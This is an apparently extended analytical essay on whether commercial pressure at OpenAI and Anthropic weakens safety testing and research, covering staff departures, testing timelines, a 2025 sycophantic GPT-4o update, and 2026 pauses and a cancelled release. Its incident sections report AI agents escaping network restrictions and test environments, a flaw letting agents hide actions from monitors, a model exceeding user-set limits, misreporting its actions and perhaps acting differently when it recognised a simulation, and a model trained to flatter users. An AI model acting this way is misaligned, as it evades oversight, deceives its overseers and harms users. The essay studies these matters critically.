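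In the same essay of 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a new model by at least six weeks to improve its safeguards. Zarkesh gave the company credit for the delay, which is evidence against reading his letter to mean that Anthropic never risks falling behind. But Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are rarely more than a few months apart. He was judging a safety decision by how much of its lead the company might lose, as Zarkesh had said the company did. Anthropic made the decision two weeks after its stock market debut, when Zarkesh had already left, so it doesn't show how leaders weighed such choices while he was there.

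Joe Benton, who had worked on Anthropic's safety team, left in late August 2026. In *Another Anthropic researcher warns of AI race risks after quitting*, Rai (2026) reported his view that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than people while "underinvesting in safety". In *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down*, Huo (2026) reported that researchers had told NPR much the same thing about the leading companies. These claims are about competition, and Benton was describing the industry as a whole. He did not say what his own team had lacked.

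### Departures over values, extinction and trust

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned on 9 February 2026, two days before news broke that OpenAI had disbanded Mission Alignment. Reporters treated the events of that week as one story. In his letter to colleagues, Sharma said he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he did not specify why he was leaving (Entrepreneur, *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026).

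Sharma's letter mentions pressure, but not clearly product pressure. Semafor's *Anthropic safety researcher quits, warning ‘world is in peril’* (2026) reported him as saying that the safety team constantly faced "pressures to set aside what matters most". The words "the safety team" are Semafor's, and Sharma may have meant Anthropic as a whole. He may have been thinking of deadlines, money or ordinary human weakness. According to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’*, his warning that the world was in peril covered a "whole series of interconnected crises", of which AI was only one. He also wrote that he had achieved what he hoped to at the company and was proud of his work there.

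Sharma saw some difference between values and conduct at Anthropic, but he didn't specify what it was or make an accusation that the company could confirm or deny. His letter doesn't support a claim that Anthropic rushed a model or overruled his team.

Jacob Coxon was far more direct when he announced on 8 September 2026 that he had left Anthropic. He wrote of it and OpenAI that "they are racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports that he had spent three years on pretraining at the two companies. His work was to make models more capable, although the outlet groups him with other departing "safety-focused researchers".

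Coxon agrees with Zarkesh about competition, as the word "racing" shows, but his central claim is about extinction. He wrote that those who build AI sincerely think it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", and that he had heard executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they toned down for the press. He can testify to what colleagues told him, but he can't establish whether they are right, or whether taking more time over each product would make a company any safer from the danger he describes. He called for agreements between labs to limit their pace, or even a temporary ban on some advances, neither of which would have much to do with where a lab puts its safety team.

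Current staff confirmed part of Coxon's account. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that he and others there did worry about this, and put the chance at more than 10% "within the next decade", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). That period runs to about 2036, some six years longer than Coxon's, so Hubinger supported the claim that staff are afraid but did not endorse the date. Two current Anthropic employees replied to Coxon in agreement, Fortune (2026) reported. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI immediately responded to requests for comment from Fortune, PBS or The Philadelphia Inquirer.

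The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) reported Coxon's departure alongside Anthropic's removal of its pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks. The dropped pledge is relevant to whether the company will slow down, but it was Zarkesh who later cited it as evidence of competitive pressure.

One former OpenAI employee, writing in an online discussion of the departures, said that they left in significant part because they found the leadership untrustworthy, and not because of bad safety policies. They wanted OpenAI to improve its security but had not left over it. If they had, they wrote, they would first have tried harder to find out what measures the company had and would have raised specific objections internally. They also thought that many policies favoured by safety advocates, including some of their own past proposals, had been largely for show.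 Richard Ngo's farewell message, which mentioned unanswered questions about OpenAI's previous year, was also partly about trust.

Employees may stop trusting executives who keep choosing products over safety. But executives can also lose trust through secrecy or through how they treat people who leave, as happened at OpenAI in 2024.

### OpenAI's non-disparagement terms

The week Leike resigned, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign an agreement that barred them from criticizing the company for the rest of their lives and from acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke its terms, risked losing company equity they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth.

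Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and would not do so if someone refused to sign. He said he had not known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Within days, the company told former employees it was releasing them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the promise was mutual.

The threat must have kept some critics silent even if OpenAI never intended to carry it out, because employees could not know that. The public record before late May 2024 therefore probably understates how many people left unhappy. Former staff criticized OpenAI much more often after May 2024. Conditions may have got worse, but it had also become safer to complain, so the two periods are hard to compare.

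After the release, companies can still require former staff to protect confidential information. This gives former staff a reason to describe a company's culture but leave out the documents, test results and dates that would let readers check their claims. Such caution may explain some of the vagueness in their statements.

### How far can the testimony be trusted?

Accounts from departing staff make dissatisfaction look more common than it was, because someone who thinks safety work is going well has less reason to resign and almost none to write an essay about it. By Kokotajlo's own figures, more than half of the AGI safety staff were still at OpenAI in August 2024.

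However, the silence of those who stayed is weak evidence that they are content. They have salaries, friendships and often equity to protect, and some think they can do more good by arguing in private. Others may have become more careful about what they said after OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, for reasons it said were unrelated to their safety concerns. These motives for silence hide discontent and so counteract the bias from self-selection. Nobody knows which effect is larger. A confidential survey of current safety staff, run by someone outside the company, would help settle this.

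Some current employees do speak in public. The day before Coxon's post became news, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto listed him with Hubinger and two other current employees who had voiced similar fears. Their statements make it harder to dismiss Coxon as a lone malcontent, but they concern the danger of AI and should not count as evidence for the separate claim that managers gave safety teams too little time.

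Financial interests can make former employees' testimony milder or more alarming. Those who keep their shares gain when the company does well, which should make them gentler. Sceptics have also suspected that talk of doom is a way of making AI products seem powerful. Coxon left two months before any of his equity would have vested and told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though it does not make his forecast more accurate.

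Staff who leave to join or found a competing lab have an interest in making their old employer look bad, if only to justify the move. Leike joined Anthropic the same month he criticized OpenAI, which is a reason to discount his general verdict on the company. It is a weaker reason to discount his account of a dispute over computing power, which others have since described. Dylan Scandinaro moved the other way, leaving Anthropic to lead OpenAI's Preparedness team. Benton joined METR, which evaluates AI models independently, so when he called for more independent evaluation he was also recommending his new employer's work.

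Alberto argued that the press pays more attention to people who move between labs than to those who leave the industry. If so, people who joined a rival are overrepresented among the best-known critics, and the public hears too little from people with less to gain from criticizing a lab. Coxon was an exception, with a post that had more than 115 million views within about a day.

Reporters also tend to merge separate complaints. Semafor wrote in February 2026 that two key members of Superalignment had quit because OpenAI put financial gain ahead of safety. If Semafor meant the team's two leaders, Leike and Sutskever, only Leike's statement supports the claim. Such errors make product pressure seem a more common reason for leaving than it was.

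The departing staff's accounts are also not independent of one another. Robinson wrote that he was "joining a parade of former colleagues" and that he agreed with other recent leavers. People who read the same essays, and often know the people who wrote them, may come to describe their experiences in the same terms, which makes their agreement look stronger than it is. This concern is weakest for the pair of Leike and Robinson, who left more than two years apart. Leike worked on long-term research and Robinson on reports for each launch, so each drew mainly on events that the other had not seen.

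## Is there evidence of product pressure beyond what leavers said?

Current staff, company documents and release dates provide evidence that doesn't depend on people who resigned. Nearly all of it concerns OpenAI. In some cases testers had only as much time as the launch date allowed, and in others the company accepted a delay after its tests went badly.

### Time for testing

In spring 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, the model that would power ChatGPT. In a July 2024 Washington Post report, reprinted by the Sun Journal, three anonymous people said some safety staff felt pressure to rush testing to meet that date. OpenAI invited employees to a launch party before testing began. GPT-4o was OpenAI's first big chance to apply its Preparedness Framework, and testers compressed the evaluations into one week despite complaints from employees.

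A member of the Preparedness team, speaking anonymously on OpenAI's behalf, told the Post that a week was enough to complete the tests, though the timing was "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed a "fallback plan" with Mira Murati and other leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that his team had already tested. The team held dry runs, booked human evaluators in several cities, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyse the results. Lindsey Held, a spokesperson, said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She said OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue safety work and would allow more time in future.

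This is the best evidence that product pressure affected release testing, because OpenAI's representative confirmed the schedule. He and the critics disagreed only about whether a week was enough. The fallback plan counts in the company's favour, since a bad result could have changed which model it released. But it also meant OpenAI could launch in May whatever the tests found. Nobody the Post quoted named a danger that longer tests would have caught, and the staff had expected GPT-4o to pass.

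Nine months later, in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that people testing OpenAI's models now had only days to assess them. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter and reported that testing had become less thorough, with fewer resources, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. Some testers had less than a week, compared with six months for GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The word "reckless" came from a current tester.

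When Obsolete asked about the story, an OpenAI spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests to keep up with "this faster cadence". Experts continued to do "deep dives" to check that the automated tests measured the right things. For the first launch under the new version, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card* reports that the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and decided that neither model reached the "High" threshold for any severe risk.

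Automation is a partial answer to the complaint. Software can run in a day tests that once took people weeks, so the number of days is a poor measure of how much testing a model received. But testing could still have become less thorough, as the complaint claims. OpenAI could respond to that claim by publishing how many hours its experts spent on each model before and after the change.

Testing time also fell earlier than the comparison with GPT-4's six months suggests, because testers had only one week for GPT-4o. The Preparedness representative told the Post that the team's reaction to that week was "Let's not do it again". If the Financial Times was right, such short testing soon became normal. Chen's July 2026 memo on shorter release cycles suggests that the pace didn't ease afterwards.

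### What the written policy allowed

On 14 April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card. A spokesperson said it "is not a frontier model" and would not get one, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI ships GPT-4.1 without a safety report* (2025). The following month OpenAI added it to ChatGPT. In OpenAI's own testing, GPT-4.1 scored 21.4 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software tasks, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand*. OpenAI had published its severe-risk findings for GPT-4o, so the public had less safety information about the model that scored higher.

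OpenAI's explanation is nevertheless consistent with its policy. The day after the launch, OpenAI promised to keep publishing such findings "with each frontier model release". Its *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model it plans to release, as well as smaller updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". In unclear cases, the company's Safety Advisory Group decides whether a model is covered, so OpenAI itself judges which models need a public account.

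OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, so outsiders could not check its safety tests, though the omission doesn't prove that OpenAI skipped them. Leaving out the card saves staff time before a launch, but nobody has reported that a deadline was the reason, so GPT-4.1 is weak evidence of product pressure.

The updated framework also made competition an explicit reason to change safeguards. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable protection, OpenAI wrote, "we may adjust our requirements". OpenAI would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and could lower its safeguards only if doing so did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also have to acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support its claim that they are stronger.

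The reasoning is about marginal risk: strict limits on OpenAI's model prevent less harm if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model. But a second unprotected model could still add to the danger, for example if it were better at the task or easier to obtain. Staying above the rival's level of protection also requires little if the rival has almost no safeguards. If several labs adopted the same rule, the least careful one would set the minimum for all of them.

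Fortune (2025) reported criticism of this clause. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the new version "clearly better" but objected that its sections on safeguards generally did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked. This omission makes the competitor clause harder to monitor, because outsiders can't easily tell when a company has lowered a standard it never stated precisely.

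The promise to acknowledge changes publicly therefore matters. Steven Adler told CyberScoop that he wanted OpenAI to be more open about having already backed off an earlier commitment to test fine-tuned models, which are models with extra training for a particular use. Readers can check his claim by comparing the two versions.

The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expected competition to affect its safeguards and planned for it, but it is not evidence that competition has lowered them. OpenAI did not invoke the clause when it announced its slowdown in August 2026 or the planned release of Astra in September.

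In the same revision, OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework's main risk categories because it judged that persuasion did not meet the definition of severe harm. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour and its investigations of misuse. Nine days later, the company began releasing an update that had an unhealthy influence on ordinary users.

### How a flattering model passed its tests

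OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more eager to please people, both by flattering them and by "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". OpenAI also described how it had trained the model, what its checks had found and why it had released the update anyway.

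The problem began in post-training. In reinforcement learning, OpenAI gives the model a prompt, scores its answers with several reward signals, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect, among other things, whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. For this update, the company added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

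OpenAI then reviewed the model before release. The model generally did well on automated tests of behaviour. When OpenAI gave it to a small number of users to compare it with the previous version (an A/B test), they seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, so they were poorly suited to catching a model that was too agreeable to everyone.

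OpenAI also had experienced staff talk to the model at length, which it informally calls "vibe checks". Some of these testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. Others were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and the testers did not explicitly flag flattery. OpenAI had no launch test for flattery, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. Some of its researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process.

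The company therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few experts were uneasy about it. It launched the update "due to the positive signals from the users who tried out the model". By Sunday 27 April, user feedback and internal data had made the problem clear. To reduce the damage, OpenAI that night changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation). On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

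OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its process. It said it would treat behaviour problems, including deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence was only qualitative and the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

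Willison (2025) thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was to trust automated evaluations and A/B tests over its expert testers. Adler's *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* emphasized that the company had not run the right tests. Both criticisms fit OpenAI's account, though a company that cancelled a launch whenever a tester felt uneasy might never release anything. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic to OpenAI. It described the review as fairly extensive, with perhaps hundreds of signals to check, and said that relying on qualitative judgements "feels risky".

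Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* argued that the release was premature. The model was not ready, but OpenAI's explanation doesn't mention a deadline. Product pressure seems to have come through user approval. OpenAI used thumbs-up ratings to train the model and similar ratings in the A/B test to help decide whether the result was good, so the test was unlikely to reveal that the company had trained the model to seek too much approval.

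This episode is close to the example missing from Zoë Hitzig's later essay on advertising, although OpenAI did not say it added the new signal to increase ChatGPT use. The Model Behavior team was still separate from post-training at the time, so having a separate team did not prevent the mistake.

### Pauses and a cancelled release in 2026

OpenAI held back work several times in the months around its July 2026 merger of safety and research. The table gives the company's reasons.

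| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI held back | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|
| By 20 July | Access to a model for long-running tasks | New kinds of failure during internal use |
| Announced 18 August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release, and its largest planned run until 28 August | The Hugging Face attack and Astra's possible "Critical" cyber rating |
| August | Parts of Astra's development and release | Its own tests of Astra's cyber capabilities |
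| 20 September to 1 October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | An agent in training reached the internet |
| Reported 28 September | The October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Its own safety tests |

Some of these decisions began with internal checks. OpenAI said in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused access to the model for long-running tasks after seeing failures that its pre-deployment tests had missed. On 7 August it concluded from its own evaluations and expert assessments that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in Astra. Astra was unreleased and was not involved in the Hugging Face attack, so no public failure of Astra forced the announcement. The Preparedness Framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had suitable safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber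 capabilities* (2026).

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It wrote that, with the right tools, Astra could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release the model but at first limit its advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers. It warned that the new safeguards would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity.

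OpenAI wrote in August that tighter security had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the models being monitored. Its willingness to accept this suggests that it did not always put its product schedule first.

But OpenAI was less prepared than it had expected to be. In April 2025 it wrote that it expected to update its framework again before any model reached the "Critical" level. It was still rewriting the framework on 18 August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), and two weeks later it gave Astra that rating. Some outside experts told Fortune (2026) in July that the models behind the Hugging Face attack might already have crossed a threshold at which OpenAI was supposed to pause their development. OpenAI disagreed, at least implicitly, by describing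 Astra as the first model it had placed at the "Critical" level.

The training pauses look more like reactions to incidents. OpenAI told reporters in August that its new measures were not simply a response to the Hugging Face attack, but it named the attack as one of two developments that made the work more urgent. It used the two weeks to isolate its research systems better and extend monitoring, which had not covered all training runs that used tools.

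The September pause followed another escape on 20 September, when an agent in training got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. In August OpenAI had said that after a highest-priority alert, staff should pause the activity unless they could establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. If this alert was highest-priority, the software worked as intended but staff responded too slowly.

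OpenAI resumed training 11 days after the pause began, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings*. During the pause, it used teams of AI agents to attack its defences. The agents found ways to escape their test environments and reach the internet, and OpenAI said it fixed the flaws before training resumed. Later that month, two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported weaknesses they had found in a pilot review earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The pause therefore led to repairs, but OpenAI alone decided when they were sufficient.

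OpenAI's decision to cancel the release of GPT-6.1 Astra is the strongest evidence that safety concerns can override a launch date. The company had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, in October. Internal tests found that the model was better than its predecessor at completing complex tasks but worse at staying within limits set by users, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. It sometimes continued without asking permission or used outside tools when that could be unsafe, and it did not always report its actions accurately. Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it "didn't quite meet the bar".

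After the flattery episode, OpenAI had promised to treat behaviour problems like these as reasons to block a launch. In 2025 it released an update with good scores despite its testers' doubts, but in 2026 it withheld a model because of its behaviour, even though the model was more useful in some respects. That decision came after the merger that critics feared would make safety staff less able to block a product, but no published account establishes who made the decision or whether Jain could have made it alone.

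Public incidents may still have affected the decision. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reported that OpenAI was under scrutiny over several security incidents, including one in which an experimental model accessed an Australian health database. Another failure that month would have been unusually damaging. OpenAI also had less to lose by holding back GPT-6.1 than by holding back a whole new generation, because it had begun releasing GPT-6 Astra only weeks earlier and could keep selling it.

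It is also hard to tell how strict OpenAI's release standard was, because the company released GPT-6 Astra despite mixed evidence on similar behaviour. In OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6 Astra was far more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to stay within its authorized scope. But in tests before the public release, the UK's AI Security Institute found that it carried out unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*. The institute ran those tests without OpenAI's standard safeguards and noted that the model may have behaved differently because it recognized a simulation. OpenAI could have had good reasons to release one model and withhold the other, but without comparable results for both, outsiders can't judge whether it applied the same standard.

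## Should exploratory safety research sit inside the teams that build and ship models?

OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because of what its staff found in testing. Exploratory safety research seldom leads to a decision like that, and a lab could stop doing it without delaying its next model.

Labs have put this work in different places. OpenAI merged its safety teams into research in 2026, while Google DeepMind had a separate exploratory team in 2024. There are good arguments for both arrangements, but most of the evidence comes from outside frontier labs. Economists, management researchers and the investigators of a space shuttle accident have studied versions of the problem.

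### The argument for integration

Someone who wants safety researchers to work alongside model builders can argue as follows.

1. Many safety problems arise during training, and people who follow the training see them sooner than people who receive the finished model.
2. Research on a model requires access to it, including its early versions, its training data and enough chips to run experiments. The builders already have all of these.
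3. A finding makes a model safer only if somebody changes how the lab trains or uses it, and the builders can do that directly.
4. A separate team has to persuade the builders, who may ignore it.

On this view, researchers will achieve more inside the teams that build models. Mark Chen gave much the same reason for OpenAI's merger.

The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users partly supports the claim that safety researchers on model teams can see problems early, because someone outside post-training would have struggled to identify the training changes behind the flattery before launch. But being close to the training was not enough, since the people who made those changes did not spot the problem either.

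Researchers also need access to models and computing power, as Superalignment's rejected requests for computing power showed, but a lab can give a separate team the same model access and a fixed quota of chips. The argument that embedded researchers can change how the lab trains a model is strongest for problems in current models and weaker for research on systems that nobody has built yet, because there is no training run to change.

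### The argument for separation

The opposing argument has three premises.

1. Launch work has deadlines and exploratory research does not, so when the same people do both, launch work comes first.
2. Managers reward what they can measure, and counting finished tests is easier than judging progress on an open question.
3. Researchers find it harder to object to a product when the people building it decide their pay and promotion.

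If these are right, researchers inside the building teams will do less exploratory work and hesitate to report results that their managers dislike.

Someone could accept the points about deadlines and measurement but doubt that researchers on product teams would soften their conclusions. A separate team also doesn't fully remove that risk, because its members still work for the company and often own shares in it. As far as is known, AGI Readiness was not part of a product group, yet Brundage found OpenAI's publishing limits too restrictive.

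The case for integration is mostly about access and influence, while the case for separation is about time, rewards and authority, so the two conflict less than they seem to. A lab could give a separate team full access to its models, or let researchers sit with the team building them while someone outside that team sets their priorities and reviews their work. But a researcher who understands a training run well enough to improve it is also the obvious person to ask for help when a launch is running late.

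### How releases can use up the year

Release deadlines could crowd out open-ended safety research. In a hypothetical example, one team does both this research and the safety work for launches, and each release occupies the whole team for four weeks. With *n* releases a year, launch work takes 4*n*/52 of the team's time.

| Releases a year | Share of the year spent on launch work | Weeks left for exploration | Weeks between launch periods, if evenly spaced |
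|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 31% | 36 | 9 |
| 8 | 62% | 20 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 77% | 12 | 1.2 |

If the lab wants to reserve a third of the year for exploration, 4*n*/52 can't exceed 2/3, which allows at most eight releases. Even then, the remaining 20 weeks are split into stretches of two and a half weeks, too short for many experiments. The share of the year spent on launches therefore understates the loss if researchers need long uninterrupted periods.

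Separating the team does not add staff time. If a third of the staff did only exploratory research, the other two thirds could still handle at most eight releases. For a ninth, the lab would have to hire people, do less work on each release or borrow the researchers. The advantage of separation is that somebody has to decide to borrow them, and others can see and contest that decision, whereas in a merged team the research can stop without anyone deciding to stop it.

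The four weeks per release could also fall as labs automate more of their tests. If each release took the team two weeks, ten releases would take 38% of the year. The team would then regain time for exploration, unless the lab used the time saved to release more models.

### Why people neglect work that nobody rewards

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom studied what happens when an employer can measure some of an employee's tasks better than others. One of their examples was a plan to pay teachers according to pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity and creative thinking.

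In the model's simplest form, a safety researcher puts effort *t*₁ into launch work and *t*₂ into exploration. The lab rewards each unit of launch work with *a*₁ and each unit of exploration with *a*₂. These rewards could be bonuses, but promotion or a manager's approval would work the same way. The effort has a personal cost, *C*, which depends only on the total. The researcher chooses *t*₁ and *t*₂ to make this as large as possible:

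*a*₁*t*₁ + *a*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

Suppose *a*₁ is larger than *a*₂. If the researcher moves one hour from exploration to launch work, total effort and its cost stay the same, but the reward rises by *a*₁ − *a*₂. The same is true of every further hour, so the researcher moves them all, and *t*₂ is zero.

The researcher puts all their effort into whichever task is rewarded more. Suppose the cost is half the square of total effort, and the reward per unit of effort is *a*₁ = 3 for launch work and *a*₂ = 2 for exploration. The researcher then does three units of launch work and no exploration. Raising *a*₂ to 2.9 changes nothing, because launch work is still rewarded slightly more. A lab that praises exploratory research, but praises shipping a little more, would get no exploratory research.

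The full model also includes measurement errors and employees' dislike of uncertain pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom used it to work out how an employer should pay people when an essential task can't be measured. They assumed that people will do some work without a bonus and, up to that amount, don't mind which task they do. The best contract is then a fixed salary with no bonus for the measurable task. For a lab, that would mean keeping the researchers in the merged team but no longer rewarding launch work more than exploration.

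Another remedy is to group tasks into jobs differently. In a model with many tasks and two identical workers, Holmstrom and Milgrom found that it was best to give one worker the tasks that were hardest to measure and the other those that were easiest. The employer could then offer strong rewards for the measurable work without drawing effort away from the rest. They suggested that the organization of corporate research might be an example. This is the closest the paper comes to arguing for a separate exploratory team.

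Several of these assumptions may not hold in a research lab. Many people join safety teams to work on open questions, so they may find an hour of exploration less burdensome than an hour of release documentation. Some would keep exploring even if launch work paid better. Managers can also assign tasks directly, and an experienced manager can judge a research memo without a numerical score. Papers bring researchers recognition and outside job offers, so for some people exploration may be the better-rewarded task. In that case, the lab would have trouble getting its launch work done.

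The model's simplest form also ignores that one task can make the other easier. Someone who has spent a month testing an AI model may find it easier to think of a good research question about it. Holmstrom and Milgrom showed that in such cases, rewarding the measurable task can be more worthwhile. But doing one task has to reduce the effort the employee needs for the other, and it isn't enough that both tasks together are valuable to the employer. Defenders of integration often say that exploratory research and launch work improve each other. If only the company benefits from this, individual researchers still have no reason to do the neglected task.

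Holmstrom and Milgrom acknowledged that their model exaggerated an employer's freedom to group tasks and left out job rotation. The model shows how unequal rewards could eliminate exploratory research, but it doesn't measure how unequal the rewards are at any lab.

### What AI ethics workers told interviewers

*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) reports evidence about launches and rewards inside technology companies. The researchers interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former AI ethics workers, about what made it hard to put their recommendations into practice.

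Most participants described colleagues who were friendly but short of time. One, whom the researchers called Sam, recalled teams saying, "We don't have time for this, we have to get to launch." Product managers, who controlled the staff and money needed to test a model for fairness or replace a flawed dataset, tended to resist recommendations that would delay a release.

Performance metrics caused a similar problem. Companies judged teams by measures such as revenue or monthly users, and some wanted equally firm numbers from ethics workers. An intern called James had to look for proof that a company would lose more money if it left its product unrestricted than if it restricted it, but he never saw evidence that strong. Engineers who received tools for measuring fairness asked what score they had to reach, and often there was no agreed answer. This resembles the multitask model, except that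 the ethics workers did not give up on their own task. Some spent their time trying to make it measurable instead of doing it.

Reorganizations themselves did damage. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out what earlier staff had tried. Ali and colleagues pointed out that such changes could also break the personal relationships that ethics workers depended on. This harm arises whether a company merges or separates teams. A lab that keeps moving its safety researchers may lose more from the moves than it gains from a better structure.

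The interviews support integration in one respect. Ethics workers had better experiences when teams consulted them while designing a product, because their suggestions could still shape it. Many teams came to them only after training a model, when changes were expensive. A separate team also can't influence products if the product managers have never heard of it. Ali and colleagues contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies, and only one of the six who replied had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

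But as well as joining product teams, the participants wanted executives to require early reviews and give ethics workers the authority to insist on changes before a launch. Without that authority, workers who objected took a personal risk. Dave, who had started his former company's AI ethics work, left partly because he expected to have to tell teams to cancel a launch, with nothing to protect him if they resented it.

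The study can't show how common these experiences were. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people, and many declined, often because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. Those who agreed may have been unusually frustrated, although people with the worst experiences may have been the least free to talk. The companies had roughly 6,000 employees or more, and the work mostly concerned harm from particular products, so the interviews are better evidence about product safety work than about open-ended research on future AI.

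### Evidence from corporate research

Studies of corporate research and development are closer to exploratory work, though they are not about safety. In *R&D, organization structure, and the development of corporate technological knowledge*, Argyres and Silverman (2004) compared companies that centralize their research with companies that leave it to their divisions. They expected centralizing research to make coordination between divisions easier and to lead researchers to explore further beyond what the company already knew. They therefore expected central research to produce inventions that draw on a wider range of technologies and have more influence on later ones.

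Yang, Criscuolo and Silverman (2022) summarized the result as showing that centralized firms search more broadly and have a broader impact. They also cited other researchers' finding that such firms produce more patents per dollar of research spending. This fits the idea that a division with products to sell will favour research close to those products.

However, it is unclear whether centralizing research makes it broader or the reverse. Argyres, Rios and Silverman (2019) wrote that the earlier studies, including the one from 2004, had shown only static associations between structure and innovation. Companies that already want ambitious research may choose to centralize it, in which case moving researchers into a central lab would not make another company's research broader.

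The comparison also fits Meta better than OpenAI. Evidence for central research is a stronger argument against Meta moving Responsible AI staff to its generative AI group than against OpenAI merging safety with research.

In *The Ambidextrous Organization*, O'Reilly and Tushman (2004) studied separate units more directly. They followed 35 attempts at breakthrough innovation by 15 business units in nine industries and grouped the attempts by organizational structure.

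| Structure | Projects | Share that produced a real innovation |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the existing departments | 7 | A quarter |
| Team drawn from several departments, outside the usual hierarchy | 9 | None |
| Independent unit without support from the hierarchy | 4 | None |
| Independent unit linked to senior management | 15 | More than 90% |

All four unsupported units failed, so independence alone did not help. The successful units had their own staff, methods and culture, but senior executives made sure they could share the company's money and expertise. O'Reilly and Tushman called this design "ambidextrous" because it let a company run its current business and explore new ones at the same time. Seven of the eight projects that switched to it from another structure improved substantially, and two of the three that switched away from it got substantially worse.

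The newspaper *USA Today* shows the danger of isolation. In 1995 it set up its website as an independent operation on a different floor, with staff from outside the paper. Other executives saw the site as a competitor and did little to help it, so it ran short of cash and began to lose talented people. In 2000 the publisher replaced the site's leader and had the heads of print, online and television meet daily. He gave the executives a shared bonus but kept the three units separate. Superalignment was short of computing power, much as the website had been short of cash.

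These results come from a small sample, and companies did not choose their structures at random. A company that believed in a project may have given it both a well-connected unit and more money, and the money may explain the project's success. O'Reilly and Tushman judged success by commercial results or by practical learning about markets and technology. Safety research may succeed by showing that a planned product is unsafe, a finding that senior executives have less reason to welcome.

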